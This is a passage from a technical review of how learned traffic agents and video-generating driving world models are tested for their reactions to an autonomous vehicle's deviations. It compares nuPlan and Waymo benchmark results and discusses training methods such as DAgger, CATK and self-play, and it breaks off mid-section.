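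In log replay, recorded traffic breaks the steering limit in 2.5% of steps, and recorded road users overlap one another in 2.25%. The road users didn't actually collide that often, so most of the overlaps must be errors in the log. SMART, CATK and TrajTok have almost exactly the same overlap rate as the log, so they have little room to improve on that measure.

### How often the models observe the ego vehicle

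All these results come from models that replanned twice a second. When Zhang and colleagues varied the interval, models generally reacted better if they replanned more than once a second, because they got updated information about the ego vehicle's actual motion sooner. The effect depended on the model, and the shortest interval wasn't always the best, because frequent replanning also makes a model build on its own errors more often.

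Models can score higher on realism when they replan less often, as Wayformer did. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models achieved better realism on Waymo's test by replanning less often than once every two seconds. Because the interval affects test results, a result at two observations a second doesn't apply to a simulator that runs the same model once a second.

### What happens to the score of the driving software

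Developers use simulated traffic mainly to judge a *planner*, the part of the driving software that chooses the ego vehicle's path. Changing the surrounding agents can change that judgement even when the planner stays the same.

Bergamini and colleagues ran the same planner with replayed traffic and with their learned agents. Rear-end collisions fell from 60 with replayed traffic, where the car behind would hit the ego vehicle whenever it drove slightly slower than in the recording, to 2 with learned agents. But cases in which the ego vehicle was too passive rose from 32 to 124, a larger change than the drop in rear-end collisions.

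In individual scenes, the planner wouldn't set off at a junction while the cars around it were standing still, because it had learned to treat their movement as a signal to go. Log replay had hidden this fault, since replayed cars always moved off as they had in the recording. However, an agent that learned from the same kind of log as the planner may share its mistakes. The learned agents had the same fault, so some of the 124 cases may have been cars waiting for one another.

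In *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues at Waymo gave planners routes that the recorded driver hadn't taken. In each of 4,406 busy scenes, they replaced the eight road users nearest to the ego vehicle's recorded path with reactive agents. The best planner's collision rate fell from 14.09% to 7.27%, and the rate for a planner trained by behaviour cloning fell from 32.29% to 17.22%. The best planner also left its route less often, which suggests that some routes had been impossible to follow unless other road users made room.

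The planner's collision rate roughly halved in both cases, but that doesn't establish which rate is more accurate. Some of the collisions with replayed traffic were certainly not the planner's fault. However, agents that yield too readily would also halve the rate, and Bronstein and colleagues note that fault is hard to determine in the remaining collisions.

### Two studies with learned traffic in nuPlan

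nuPlan's closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards progress, comfort and keeping a safe time to collision. An at-fault collision or leaving the drivable area reduces a scene's score to zero. For years, the benchmark's reactive traffic consisted of IDM cars. In late 2025 two teams replaced them with learned agents, and reached different conclusions.

In nuPlan-R, Peng and colleagues used a diffusion model that updates agents ten times a second. On Test14-hard, a set of difficult scenes, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 75.19 with IDM agents but 67.33 with learned ones. PlanTF, which learned by imitation, rose from 60.34 to 73.41, overtaking PDM-Closed. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from simplistic traffic and that their new benchmark is fairer to learned planners.

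Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, trained SMART on nuPlan and put it in the same simulator, with a new observation every half second. In their results PDM-Closed stays far ahead of PlanTF on the same set of scenes:

| Ego vehicle's planner | Peng and colleagues: IDM traffic | Peng and colleagues: learned traffic | Hagedorn and colleagues: IDM traffic | Hagedorn and colleagues: SMART traffic |
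|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 | 76 | 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 76.1 | 67.4 | 76 | 72 |
| IDM (rules) | 62.3 | 57.5 | 62 | 55 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 60.3 | 73.4 | 59 | 58 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68.8 | 75.7 | 68 | 63 |
| Replay of the recorded ego path | 68.8 | 85.9 | 69 | 64 |

The two teams' scores with IDM traffic differ by at most two points, so most of their disagreement comes from the learned agents, not from differences in the basic set-up.

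Hagedorn and colleagues tested 14 planners, including the replayed human driver, and nearly all scored lower when SMART replaced IDM. On Val14, a broader and easier set of 1,090 scenes, imitation planners lost 5.2 points on average, planners that mix rules with learning lost 3.3, and purely rule-based planners lost 2.0. On the hard set, imitation planners lost the least, at 2.8 points. These averages are rough because there were only two rule-based planners.

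They also say that IDM traffic distorts rankings. On the hard set, though, the order of the planners hardly changes when the traffic does. Diffusion Planner overtakes one competitor, PlanTF overtakes the IDM planner, and three planners that had tied at 76 get slightly different scores. CaRL, which was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, comes first with both kinds of traffic (85 and 82).

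In lane changes and turns, scores with SMART agents fell less than the total scores did, or even rose, because SMART agents, unlike IDM cars, respond to vehicles in neighbouring lanes. An IDM planner among IDM cars does particularly badly in these manoeuvres, since neither responds to the other until they are in the same lane.

Hagedorn and colleagues then tried 30 lane-change scenes with extra vehicles added, ten at each of three traffic densities. In the densest traffic, the scores of several learned planners dropped sharply when SMART replaced IDM, with two falling from 61 to 0. PDM-Closed fell from 62 to 46. The team attributes the learned planners' drops to scenes too far outside their training data. The added vehicles probably took SMART outside its training data too, so errors in its behavior could account for some of the drop. Each score is also based on only ten scenes.

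### Why the two studies disagree

The best clue is in the bottom row of the table, where the ego vehicle repeats what the human driver did, as a control. This replayed driver scores 17 points higher with nuPlan-R's agents than with IDM cars, and five points lower with the SMART agents than with IDM cars. nuPlan-R's traffic therefore fits around the recorded ego path far better, as it would if the agents stayed close to their own recorded paths.

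The design of nuPlan-R makes this likely. Only the agents that interact most with the ego vehicle use the learned model, and the others replay the log. The learned agents also receive goals. If those goals come from the log, they steer the agents back towards where the recorded drivers went.

Scores from ordinary log replay support the same conclusion. *PlanAgent* (2024), a paper about another planner, reports that PDM-Closed scored 65.07 and the IDM planner 56.16 on the hard set with replayed traffic. Both scores are within about two points of the planners' nuPlan-R scores, 67.33 and 57.49, and much further from their scores with IDM traffic.

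Imitation planners tend to do well in replayed traffic. *CaRL* (2025) reports that Diffusion Planner scores 90 points on Val14 with replayed traffic and 83 with IDM cars. One reason may be that the replayed cars' movements indicate what the recorded ego driver did. Bronstein and colleagues found that planners with no route information still followed the recorded driver's route in roughly three-quarters of scenes, even where other routes were available. PlanTF's 13-point rise in nuPlan-R may therefore reflect how closely the traffic resembles the log as much as how well PlanTF interacts with it.

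Even so, one can't conclude that the SMART agents are better. When the ego vehicle repeats its recorded drive, good agents should usually leave it unharmed, but that drive scores 94 on Val14 with replayed traffic and only 76 with SMART. The score does not distinguish between two possible explanations. The SMART agents may have failed to respond to the ego vehicle, or they may have chosen other reasonable actions, to which a real driver would have adapted but a replayed one could not.

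The SMART traffic also lacks variety, because Hagedorn and colleagues always select each agent's most probable next movement to make results repeatable. If 57.5% of drivers would brake in some situation and the model has learned this correctly, every simulated driver will brake, so the planner is never tested against drivers who don't.

Both teams argue, mainly by comparing their agents with the log, that the agents are more realistic than IDM cars. Hagedorn and colleagues found that SMART agents are on average 0.75 m from their recorded positions over eight seconds, against 9.60 m for IDM cars. Peng and colleagues show that times to collision in their traffic are distributed more like those in the log. These are good reasons to believe that the agents drive like people in recorded situations. But neither team compared how the agents and real drivers respond to the same ego manoeuvre, so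 neither study can establish which agents respond correctly when the planner departs from the log.

### The same planners in eight kinds of traffic

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, compared five planners in eight kinds of traffic. They chose 1,000 highly interactive scenes from the Waymo dataset and gave a planner zero for a scene if it caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its goal. Here are four of the planners in five of the traffic types:

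| Planner | IDM | Log replay | SMART | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM (rules) | 24.0 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 16.5 | 34.0 |
| SMART (imitation) | 27.7 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 21.5 | 34.9 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 46.7 | 38.8 | 48.5 | 44.3 | 58.4 |
| PDM and PPO combined | 48.5 | 41.7 | 54.1 | 47.6 | 64.0 |

The cautious and aggressive agents share one network, which learned by driving against copies of itself. The network takes as input the weight to place on each goal, such as avoiding collisions, and changing these weights makes an agent more cautious or more aggressive.

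PPO beats SMART by 19 points in IDM traffic but by only one in replayed traffic. In a second set of 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, the SMART planner got its best score in replayed traffic, while the other four planners each got their worst. This fits the idea that log-like traffic favours planners that imitate the log, and that idea doesn't depend on anything specific to nuPlan.

All five planners also scored lower among cautious agents than among aggressive ones. The planners had to reach a goal in time, and slow or hesitant traffic can block the way. Overly accommodating agents can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on how much the score rewards progress.

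The PPO planner had also trained against copies of itself, and it scored highest, 59.5, when driving among them. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that such planners overfit to the traffic they trained with. A developer who trains and tests a planner with the same agents won't notice the overfitting.

Until someone shows which agents respond correctly, it is safer to report a planner's score with several kinds of agent. *Driving is a Game* (2025) does this for nuPlan, using log replay, IDM cars and SMART agents. If one planner beats another with all three, the choice of agents matters less. The choice does matter for PDM-Closed and PlanTF, because their order on the hard set depends on whose learned agents are used.

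### Scores that reward similarity to the log

Better agents wouldn't remove every bias, because some scoring rules compare the ego vehicle with the recording. If the planner merges one second earlier than the recorded driver and continues at 80 km/h, it will be 22 m ahead of its recorded position. A rule that requires it to stay within a few metres of that position will penalise it for the rest of the scene, even if the merge inconvenienced nobody.

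Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, measured the size of this effect. They ran their own planner in 150 Waymo scenes and scored it on 25 rules. Two of the rules compare the ego vehicle with its recorded path, so replaying the recording satisfies them perfectly by definition. The gap between the replayed driver and the planner splits into two parts:

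$$\sum_r w_r\,(c_r^{*}-c_r)=\sum_{r\in L}w_r\,(100-c_r)+\sum_{r\notin L}w_r\,(c_r^{*}-c_r)$$

Here $c_r$ is the planner's compliance with rule $r$ in per cent, $c_r^{*}$ is the replayed driver's compliance, $w_r$ is the rule's weight, and $L$ is the set of rules tied to the log. The first part can never favour the planner, however well it drives.

On the two rules that refer to the log, the planner scored 10.1 points worse than the replayed driver. On 16 safety and traffic rules that don't refer to the log, the average difference was 0.04 points, with a confidence interval from 1.07 points worse to 0.52 better. With equal weights, the two log-based rules account for about 0.8 of the 1.04 points by which the planner trailed overall. Leaving them out changed the planner's result from 44 losses and 32 wins to 30 losses and 34 wins.

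Although the average was near zero, the planner was two to three points worse than the human at staying on the drivable surface and within the speed limit, mostly in scenes where it strayed far from the log. It was better than the human on other rules, such as following distance.

How much this matters in nuPlan is less clear, because descriptions of its score differ. Hagedorn and colleagues mention progress, time to collision and comfort, while *PlanAgent* also lists similarity to human driving and measures progress along the recorded driver's route. To the extent that such terms count, a planner loses points for the deviations from the log that reactive traffic is meant to make testable.

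Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest that the scores in both nuPlan studies shifted partly because the recorded path becomes harder to follow as agents react more, and planners lose points for leaving it. They tested only IDM agents and their own set of rules, so this remains a conjecture. It also can't explain the bottom row of the nuPlan comparison. The replayed driver's score rose by 17 points with one set of learned agents and fell by five with the other, even though that driver follows the recorded path perfectly in any traffic.

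## Testing world models that generate video

The traffic models tested so far move boxes around a map. A *driving world model* instead generates the images that the ego vehicle's camera would record next, given the images so far and an ego action, usually a path to follow. Developers want these models because driving software increasingly works directly from camera images. Waymo (2026) uses one to answer "what if" questions, such as whether its software could safely have driven more confidently in a situation where it yielded.

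A paired test also works for models that generate video, but the video doesn't list positions and speeds. The tester has to confirm that the ego vehicle carried out the deviation, then estimate the other vehicles' motion from the images. An error in either step can look like a reaction or hide one.

### Which program moves the other vehicles

Some world models take the future positions of all vehicles as input and only render them as video. *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the vehicles can't react if those positions come from a log. In that case, the model is replaying the log with realistic images.

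The positions can also come from a separate traffic simulator. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a set-up in which a simulator keeps track of the road and the other vehicles, and the video model turns that information into camera images. A tester can then take the vehicles' positions straight from the simulator and use the methods already described. Testing is harder when the video model itself predicts how the other vehicles will move, as CausalDrive, ReactDrive and BirdDreams do.

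### Checking that the ego vehicle followed its command

An ordinary traffic simulator moves the ego vehicle exactly along the path the tester imposes. A world model takes that path as one of several inputs, and the video it generates may match the path only loosely or not at all. If the tester commands a merge but the ego vehicle never merges in the video, a following vehicle that keeps its speed has not responded incorrectly.

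The usual check is to estimate the camera's motion from the generated video and compare it with the command. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ReactDrive* for six models, each of which generated 4.8 seconds of video. For lane changes in nuPlan scenes, the generated path was on average 3.2 m from the commanded one for ReactDrive, 3.5 m for Cosmos3 and 21 m for Vista, a model from 2024. A traffic lane is about 3.5 m wide, but part of each error lies along the road, so an error of 3.2 m doesn't mean that the vehicle missed its lane. A tester should therefore report the sideways error separately.

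Estimates of the camera's motion also contain errors. *VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured them by running three estimation methods on simulated videos where the vehicle's exact motion was known. The average position errors were 0.51, 0.59 and 2.20 m, and the errors in forward speed during hard braking were 0.90, 0.98 and 1.57 m/s. Even the best method's typical errors exceed thresholds such as 0.3 m or 0.5 m/s for marking when a deviation starts, so reaction times measured from video will be less precise.

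Generated video is probably harder to measure than those clean simulated clips. According to *Action Forcing* (2026), camera estimators generally assume a rigid scene and become unreliable when the generated scene deforms. The paper therefore also uses cruder checks. One reverses the commanded directions to see whether the motion in the video reverses too. Another counts how many image features still line up after six seconds, to find videos that barely move. *CtrlWAM* (2026) gives a model stop and accelerate commands from the same initial scene and compares how far the viewpoint advances. Such checks can't confirm a gap of 10 m, but they detect a model that doesn't follow its commands.

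Discarding the videos in which the ego vehicle did not follow its command can bias the result. Suppose the follower makes room in 50 of 100 videos. The model completes the commanded merge in 45 of those 50, but in only 15 of the other 50, because drivers in its training data rarely merged into a closing gap. If the tester keeps only the completed merges, the follower makes room in 45 of 60, or 75% instead of 50%. The tester should report the rate before and after discarding videos, and how many were discarded.

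### Recovering the other vehicles' motion

The camera moves with the ego vehicle, so the images show only how other vehicles move relative to it. For an oncoming car, the tester has to subtract the ego speed from the closing speed $c$:

$$v_{\text{other}}=c-v_{\text{ego}}$$

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to turn across the path of an oncoming car travelling at 50 km/h. The tester commands the ego vehicle to move forward at 20 km/h, but in the video it stays still, so the closing speed is 50 km/h. If the tester subtracts the commanded 20 km/h from the closing speed, they will wrongly conclude that the oncoming car slowed to 30 km/h to let the ego vehicle turn.

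The same mistake can hide a real reaction. Suppose the command is 10 km/h, but the ego vehicle moves at 20 km/h and the oncoming car slows to 40 km/h. The closing speed is 60 km/h, and subtracting the commanded speed gives 50 km/h, so the oncoming car appears to have kept its speed. Using the ego speed estimated from the video avoids most of this error, but any error in that estimate also affects the other car's estimated speed.

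Distances are also hard to estimate from images. With a focal length of $f$ pixels, a car of height $H$ at distance $Z$ appears $h=fH/Z$ pixels tall. If $f$ is 1,000, a car 1.5 m tall appears 50 pixels tall at 30 m, and an error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 0.6 m. At 60 m, the same error changes it by about 2.4 m. By comparison, a car that brakes at 1.5 m/s² for one second ends up only 0.75 m behind where it would have been at constant speed. Averaging over frames reduces the error unless the detector makes the same error in each frame.

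Seo and colleagues add that the same sideways shift in pixels corresponds to different speeds at different distances, and that vehicles often hide one another. Their model also generates a schematic video of the scene from above, covering a square about 69 m across at a fixed scale. A tester could read positions much more easily from this video than from the camera video, after checking that the two agree.

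Generated vehicles can also vanish or change shape. A car that vanishes can't hit anything, so counting collisions doesn't show whether a car gave way or vanished.

A front camera doesn't show the car behind, so in the running example the follower is out of view once the ego vehicle has merged ahead of it. A model that generates only the front view is better tested with manoeuvres that keep the reacting vehicle visible, such as a turn across oncoming traffic.

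### CausalDrive and the polite prompt

Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDrive*, built a model that generates video from one front-camera image, an ego path and a text prompt. They gave it aggressive ego paths, such as forced cut-ins, and counted how often the neighbouring vehicles "correctly decelerate":

| Model | Neighbours yield | False collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.0% | 100.0% |
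| Vista | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| CausalDrive with the prompt "Polite" | 82.0% | 18.0% |

The yielding and collision rates add up to 100% in every row, so the collision rates probably add no information. The table also doesn't give the number of cut-ins, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

The main difficulty is the prompt. Yan and colleagues describe it as a setting for the whole scene, and explain that a "Polite" scene makes yielding more likely for all road users. The 82.0% is therefore the yielding rate among drivers whom the prompt had made polite. To find out how much of it is a response to the cut-in, one would need results with the same prompt but no cut-in, and with the cut-in but no prompt. Two models could both reach 82% and be very different, as these invented figures show:

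| Condition | Model A slows down | Model B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Polite prompt, cut-in | 82% | 82% |
| Polite prompt, no cut-in | 6% | 75% |
| No prompt, cut-in | 60% | 15% |

Model A has learned to respond to the cut-in, and the prompt makes it respond more often. Model B slows down mostly because of the prompt. The published results include neither these comparisons nor one with an aggressive prompt.

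The prompts could plausibly have acted as instructions, given how the team produced them. A vision-language model described short pieces of each training clip, and a language model combined the descriptions into a summary that included the key interactions. Because the summary covered the whole sequence, the text used in training could include how an encounter would end. Tung and colleagues found a similar leak from text instructions in other simulators.

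The training examples may also have favoured yielding. SocioDrive-Bench, which the team built for training and testing, contains 20,000 clips, 80% from nuPlan and 20% from the CARLA simulator. It counts a cut-in within 15 m ahead of a car as a valid interaction only if that car then brakes harder than 1.5 m/s² or the time to collision suddenly drops. If 875 of 1,000 following cars braked after a cut-in, a rule based on braking alone would drop the other 125, and every following car in the remaining examples would brake. CausalDrive also trained on other nuPlan driving, which should weaken this effect.

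Vista's 12.5% is also hard to interpret. In the ReactDrive tests, Vista strayed very far from commanded lane changes, so some of its cut-ins may never have happened. Yan and colleagues checked ego control by estimating the ego path from generated video, and CausalDrive followed its commands better than Vista, but they report this check for nuPlan as a whole, not for the forced cut-ins. Vista also received no prompt, and CausalDrive's training included unsafe manoeuvres, as in an earlier model called ReSim, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the training data.

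CausalDrive generates only the front view, and the paper's main text doesn't explain how the team measured braking by the car behind, which the camera can't see.

A prompt could still help a tester run driving software against both accommodating and assertive traffic. But it doesn't show how common each kind of driver is, and the study doesn't compare the 82.0% with any measurement of real drivers.

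### What ReactDrive's results measure

ReactDrive adds a module to Cosmos3 that forecasts the positions and speeds of up to 16 vehicles in front of the camera. The video generator then uses these forecasts when it draws the scene. Wang and colleagues tested the other vehicles' motion first with recorded ego paths and then with changed ones:

| Measure | Ego path | ReactDrive | Cosmos3 |
|---|---|---|---|
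| Displacement error of other vehicles, Waymo | Recorded | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Displacement error of other vehicles, nuPlan | Recorded | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Collision rate, Waymo | Changed | 0.26% | 0.47% |
| Collision rate, nuPlan | Changed | 0.09% | 0.53% |

The displacement errors measure how well the model reproduces logged traffic when the ego vehicle does what it did in the log, not how the model responds to an intervention. The team measured how far the centre of each vehicle's box was from its place in the recorded video and divided that distance by the height of the box, so the errors are not in metres.

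This measure can miss braking almost entirely. For a camera 1.5 m above the road with the focal length used above, if a car directly ahead ends up at 25 m instead of 30 m, the centre of its box moves by only a tenth of the box's height. A sideways error of 1.5 m moves it by a full box height.

The collision rates come from an intervention in which the team imposed left and right lane changes, acceleration, deceleration and stopping on 100 scenes from each dataset, producing 500 videos per model and dataset. The rate is the percentage of sampled frames in which a detected vehicle overlaps the area just ahead of the ego vehicle, not the percentage of videos with a crash. If the team sampled every frame, 0.26% is about 62 of 24,000 frames, and two videos with a vehicle in that area for three seconds each would account for nearly all of them.

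A low collision rate doesn't show that other traffic reacted. When the ego vehicle stops, the car that has to respond is usually behind it, so ReactDrive's collision rate of 0.00% for stopping shows mainly that the ego vehicle stopped. A model can also get a low collision rate by not following its commands. In nuPlan scenes with acceleration or deceleration, GEM was 6.6 m from the commanded path on average and Cosmos3 was 2.7 m from it, yet GEM had half the collision rate (0.19% against 0.38%).

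Removing the forecasting module raised ReactDrive's collision rate on Waymo scenes from 0.26% to 0.45%, about the same as Cosmos3's. This suggests that the module helps, but the ego vehicle also followed its commands less closely without it, with an average error of 2.19 m instead of 1.86 m. The version without the module scored slightly better on a standard measure of image quality, so image quality did not indicate which version had fewer collisions.

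The human ratings are the most direct evidence about reactions. Thirty-four people watched pairs of videos with the same changed ego action, without knowing which model made each video. They judged ReactDrive's surrounding vehicles to respond more appropriately in 598 of 623 comparisons (96.0%). The comparisons pool five competing models, some of which followed commands very badly. But weak competitors can't explain the whole result. If each competitor appeared in about 125 comparisons and all 25 of ReactDrive's losses were against Cosmos3, ReactDrive would still have won 80% of its comparisons with Cosmos3.

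Other qualities could have influenced the raters, though. The same people, judging the same pairs, preferred ReactDrive in 86.7% of cases for ego control and 91.8% for visual quality. Preferences also only rank the models and, like other ratings, can't establish whether vehicles yield at the right rate.

Seo and colleagues had 25 people make 375 comparisons between BirdDreams and a version of OmniDreams that had to predict the other vehicles' motion from camera video alone. The raters preferred BirdDreams in 57% of comparisons and the OmniDreams version in 24%, with 19% ties. They also gave reasons, flagging a missing reaction in 11% of comparisons for BirdDreams and 19% for the OmniDreams version, and impossible motion in 9% for BirdDreams and 27% for the OmniDreams version.

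But raters flagged faults only in the video they had rejected, and they rejected BirdDreams much less often. Among rejected videos, they flagged a missing reaction in about 46% of those from BirdDreams and 33% of those from its competitor. They flagged impossible motion in 38% and 47%, respectively. This suggests that much of BirdDreams' advantage came from avoiding impossible motion rather than from better reactions. It doesn't mean that BirdDreams reacts worse, because the rejected videos aren't a fair sample.

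Two features of ReactDrive's design also need further testing. The forecasting module receives the whole future ego path at once, so other vehicles could respond to a manoeuvre before it begins. The identical-prefix check would detect this, but the published evaluation doesn't include it. The module also always produces the same forecast for a given history and ego path, so it can't represent both outcomes when some drivers would brake and others wouldn't. In BirdDreams, by contrast, the same scene and ego path led to a collision with one random seed and no collision with another.

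### A simulated test with a known outcome

All these studies lack a recording of what should have happened. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang and colleagues obtained one by running scripted scenes in CARLA. They asked the single-episode question, which here is what the camera would have shown if the ego vehicle had moved differently.

Each of the 186 cases has three runs. In the first, the ego vehicle follows its original path and an event occurs, such as a car emerging from a side street. In the second, the ego vehicle accelerates, brakes or stops, and the event occurs exactly as before. The third repeats the changed ego path without the event. Each run has 1.5 seconds of history and one second to predict.

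The team scored a generated video $\hat Y$ by whether it looked more like the second run, $P$, or the third, $U$:

$$\mathrm{Rec}(\hat Y)=\frac{\Delta(\hat Y)-\Delta(U)}{\Delta(P)-\Delta(U)},\qquad \Delta(\hat Y)=s(\hat Y,P)-s(\hat Y,U)$$

Here $s$ is the similarity between image features from a pretrained network. A video that matches the run with the event scores 1, and one that matches the run without it scores 0. Given only the history and the new ego path, Vista scored 0.38 and DrivingWorld 0.31.

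The team then added the missing evidence in three steps. The first, *abduction*, infers the state of the world from the rest of the recording, here by estimating the distance of every visible point. The second, *action*, moves the camera to the new ego path. In the third, *prediction*, the world model fills in the parts of the picture that the recording didn't show. The scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67.

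The other vehicles follow a script, so nobody has to decide how they would have reacted. This isolates the value of knowing how the recorded episode continued. The score is less effective at distinguishing that episode from similar ones. When the team used evidence from a different case with a similar event, the two models still scored 0.62 and 0.64, although a separate measure of image difference got much worse.

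The low scores without the extra evidence don't show that Vista and DrivingWorld would fail a developer's test. A model can't tell from the history whether the car in the side street will pull out. If such cars pull out half the time, even a model that correctly predicts the effect of an intervention would show the car pulling out in half of its videos and score about 0.5 on average.

This benchmark does not test reactions to the ego vehicle. By design, it scores vehicles that never react as correct, and it would penalize a model for generating a vehicle that braked in response to the new ego path. Zhang and colleagues chose a one-second window partly because drivers need about that long to respond. Over longer periods, their method has the same fault as log replay. In their example, a pedestrian who would have stopped if the ego vehicle had slowed down keeps walking, because that is what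 the recording shows.

One proposal is to extend the benchmark to simulated traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle. If the simulated vehicles followed a known rule and the window lasted several seconds, the second run would contain the correct reaction, and a tester could compare the generated vehicles with it directly.

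## Which training methods improve the response

When a paired test shows a wrong response, the change to make in training depends on whether the fault comes from drift, causal confusion, a lack of support or a hidden common cause. Most training methods address the first three. Researchers have usually judged these methods by realism scores or collision counts, and have seldom compared responses to an imposed ego deviation before and after applying them.

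### Expert correction and perturbed recordings

An early remedy for drift was to ask an expert what to do in the situations the policy gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, called their version DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it reaches.
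3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole set, and repeat from step 2.

DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. In theory, the policy's total penalty over $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by roughly $uT\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A follower that strays 0.3 m from the centre of its lane is easy to correct, so $u$ is small. But if the ego vehicle merges at 60 km/h, 10 m ahead of a follower at 80 km/h, and the follower does not react for 1.5 seconds, even an expert can no longer avoid the crash, so $u$ is large.

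For traffic agents, the expert would be a person driving the car behind. If the developer also chose the ego vehicle's manoeuvres, the method would remove hidden common causes as well as drift, because the ego vehicle's actions would no longer depend on anything the driver did. Collecting the data would be as much work as the driving-simulator experiments described earlier. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024) note in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* that such experts aren't readily available for traffic simulation.

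In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) generated the corrections automatically. They had trained a driving policy at Waymo on 30 million examples, about 60 days of driving, but it still got stuck behind parked cars on narrow streets or hit them. So they took recorded paths, moved each midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, and turned the car's heading by up to 60 degrees. They fitted a smooth curve from the original start, through the new midpoint, to the original end. This gave the policy examples of a car returning from a slightly wrong position. They weighted the altered examples a tenth as much as real ones so that the policy wouldn't learn to swerve.

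The team also addressed causal confusion. A network that receives its own past motion may learn to stop at a stop sign only if it is already slowing down. They therefore removed the past motion from half of the training examples and left only the current position, which forced the network to use the rest of the scene.

Neither change teaches a follower to respond to a cut-in. Moving a car by half a metre doesn't create a cut-in, and the correction always ends where the recorded driver ended up, even if a deviating ego vehicle would now be there. Bansal and colleagues were training the ego vehicle, and thought merging might require reinforcement learning with simulated traffic.

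Training with small random perturbations hasn't helped traffic agents much, even on realism. Zhang and colleagues continued training one SMART model with the perturbation methods of two earlier traffic models, and its realism score fell slightly with either method, from 0.758 to about 0.756.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own rollouts

A developer could instead let the agents drive and train them to return to the log from wherever they end up. But the log records only one of many reasonable futures. If the recorded driver turned left at a junction and the simulated one goes straight on, steering back towards the left turn is bad driving.

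CATK, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed, keeps the rollouts close enough to the log for such corrections to make sense. It starts from a model trained by behaviour cloning, which chooses each half-second movement from a vocabulary $V$ of 2,048. At each step, every agent takes the 32 movements with the highest probability under the model and carries out the one that ends nearest to its recorded position. The training target is the movement that would have ended nearest out of all 2,048:

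$$c_t=\arg\min_{c\,\in\,\text{top-}K} d\big(f(s_t,c),\hat s_{t+1}\big),\qquad \hat c_t=\arg\min_{c\,\in\,V} d\big(f(s_t,c),\hat s_{t+1}\big)$$

Here $f(s_t,c)$ is where movement $c$ takes the agent from its current state, $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the agent's next state in the log, $d$ is the distance between them, and $K$ is 32. The agent executes $c_t$, and training raises the probability of $\hat c_t$. With $K=1$, agents would always choose their most probable movement and could drift far from the log. With $K=2{,}048$, they would follow the log as closely as the vocabulary allows, which is ordinary behaviour cloning.

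Fine-tuning with CATK addresses drift, because agents practise in situations that their own errors produce. On Waymo's 2024 leaderboard, a SMART model with 7 million parameters scored 0.7702 after this fine-tuning, while a version with 102 million parameters and no fine-tuning scored 0.7614. Some of that lead came from better settings, which were found through an extensive search. With them, the small model reached 0.7671 without CATK, so CATK added about 0.003. The score fell to 0.648 when agents sampled freely from their five most probable movements during fine-tuning instead of staying near the log.

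CATK is also one of the few training methods whose effect has been tested when the ego vehicle departs from the log. In ReactSim-Bench, Zhang and colleagues found practically the same number of at-fault collisions with CATK as without it.

That is unsurprising, because the training target always comes from the log, so the method can't teach agents how to respond when the log no longer applies. Suppose a developer imposed the early merge during CATK training, and the follower correctly braked and fell 2 m behind its recorded position. At 80 km/h, the recorded car covers 11.1 m in the next half second. The target would then be the movement closest to 13.1 m, enough to cover that distance and close the 2 m gap, so the follower would be trained to drive towards the ego vehicle at about 94 km/h.

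### Self-play, with and without human data

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. It doesn't need a recorded action to copy, so it can learn in situations that nobody recorded. In *self-play*, copies of the same policy control all the road users. Early copies drive almost at random, so each agent encounters sudden stops and reckless cut-ins that logs rarely contain. The agents therefore practise a wider range of situations, and because they train in closed loop, they also learn to recover from their own errors.

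Nothing in this process makes the agents follow human conventions. If the reward covers only reaching a destination safely, they may learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Two copies of an agent could also settle on a right-of-way rule for merging that no human driver would expect. GIGAFLOW, an earlier system trained without human data, needed nine separately tuned reward terms to produce natural driving.

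*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* replaces most of that tuning with a small recording. The team first trained a behaviour-cloning model on 200 recorded drives of nine seconds each, 30 minutes in total, and then froze it. They trained a second policy by self-play for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. An agent gets +1 for coming within 2 m of its goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The training loss also penalises differences from the frozen model:

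$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{o}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the loss of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the second, $\tau$ is the frozen model, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much their action probabilities differ in a situation $o$. The average is over situations the policy itself reaches, and the weight $\lambda$ is 0.075.

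The team compared the result with self-play alone and with a SMART model that had received CATK fine-tuning and learned from the full Waymo dataset:

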